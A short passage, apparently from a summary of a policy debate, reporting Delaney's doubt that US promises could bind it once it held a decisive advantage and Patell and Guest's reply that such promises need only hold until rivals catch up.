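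Delaney doubts that anything the United States did beforehand could bind it once it had a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest accept that this is the hardest case, but point out that rivals may be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, and may expect to catch up if it is. A promise would then have to hold only until the rivals caught up.
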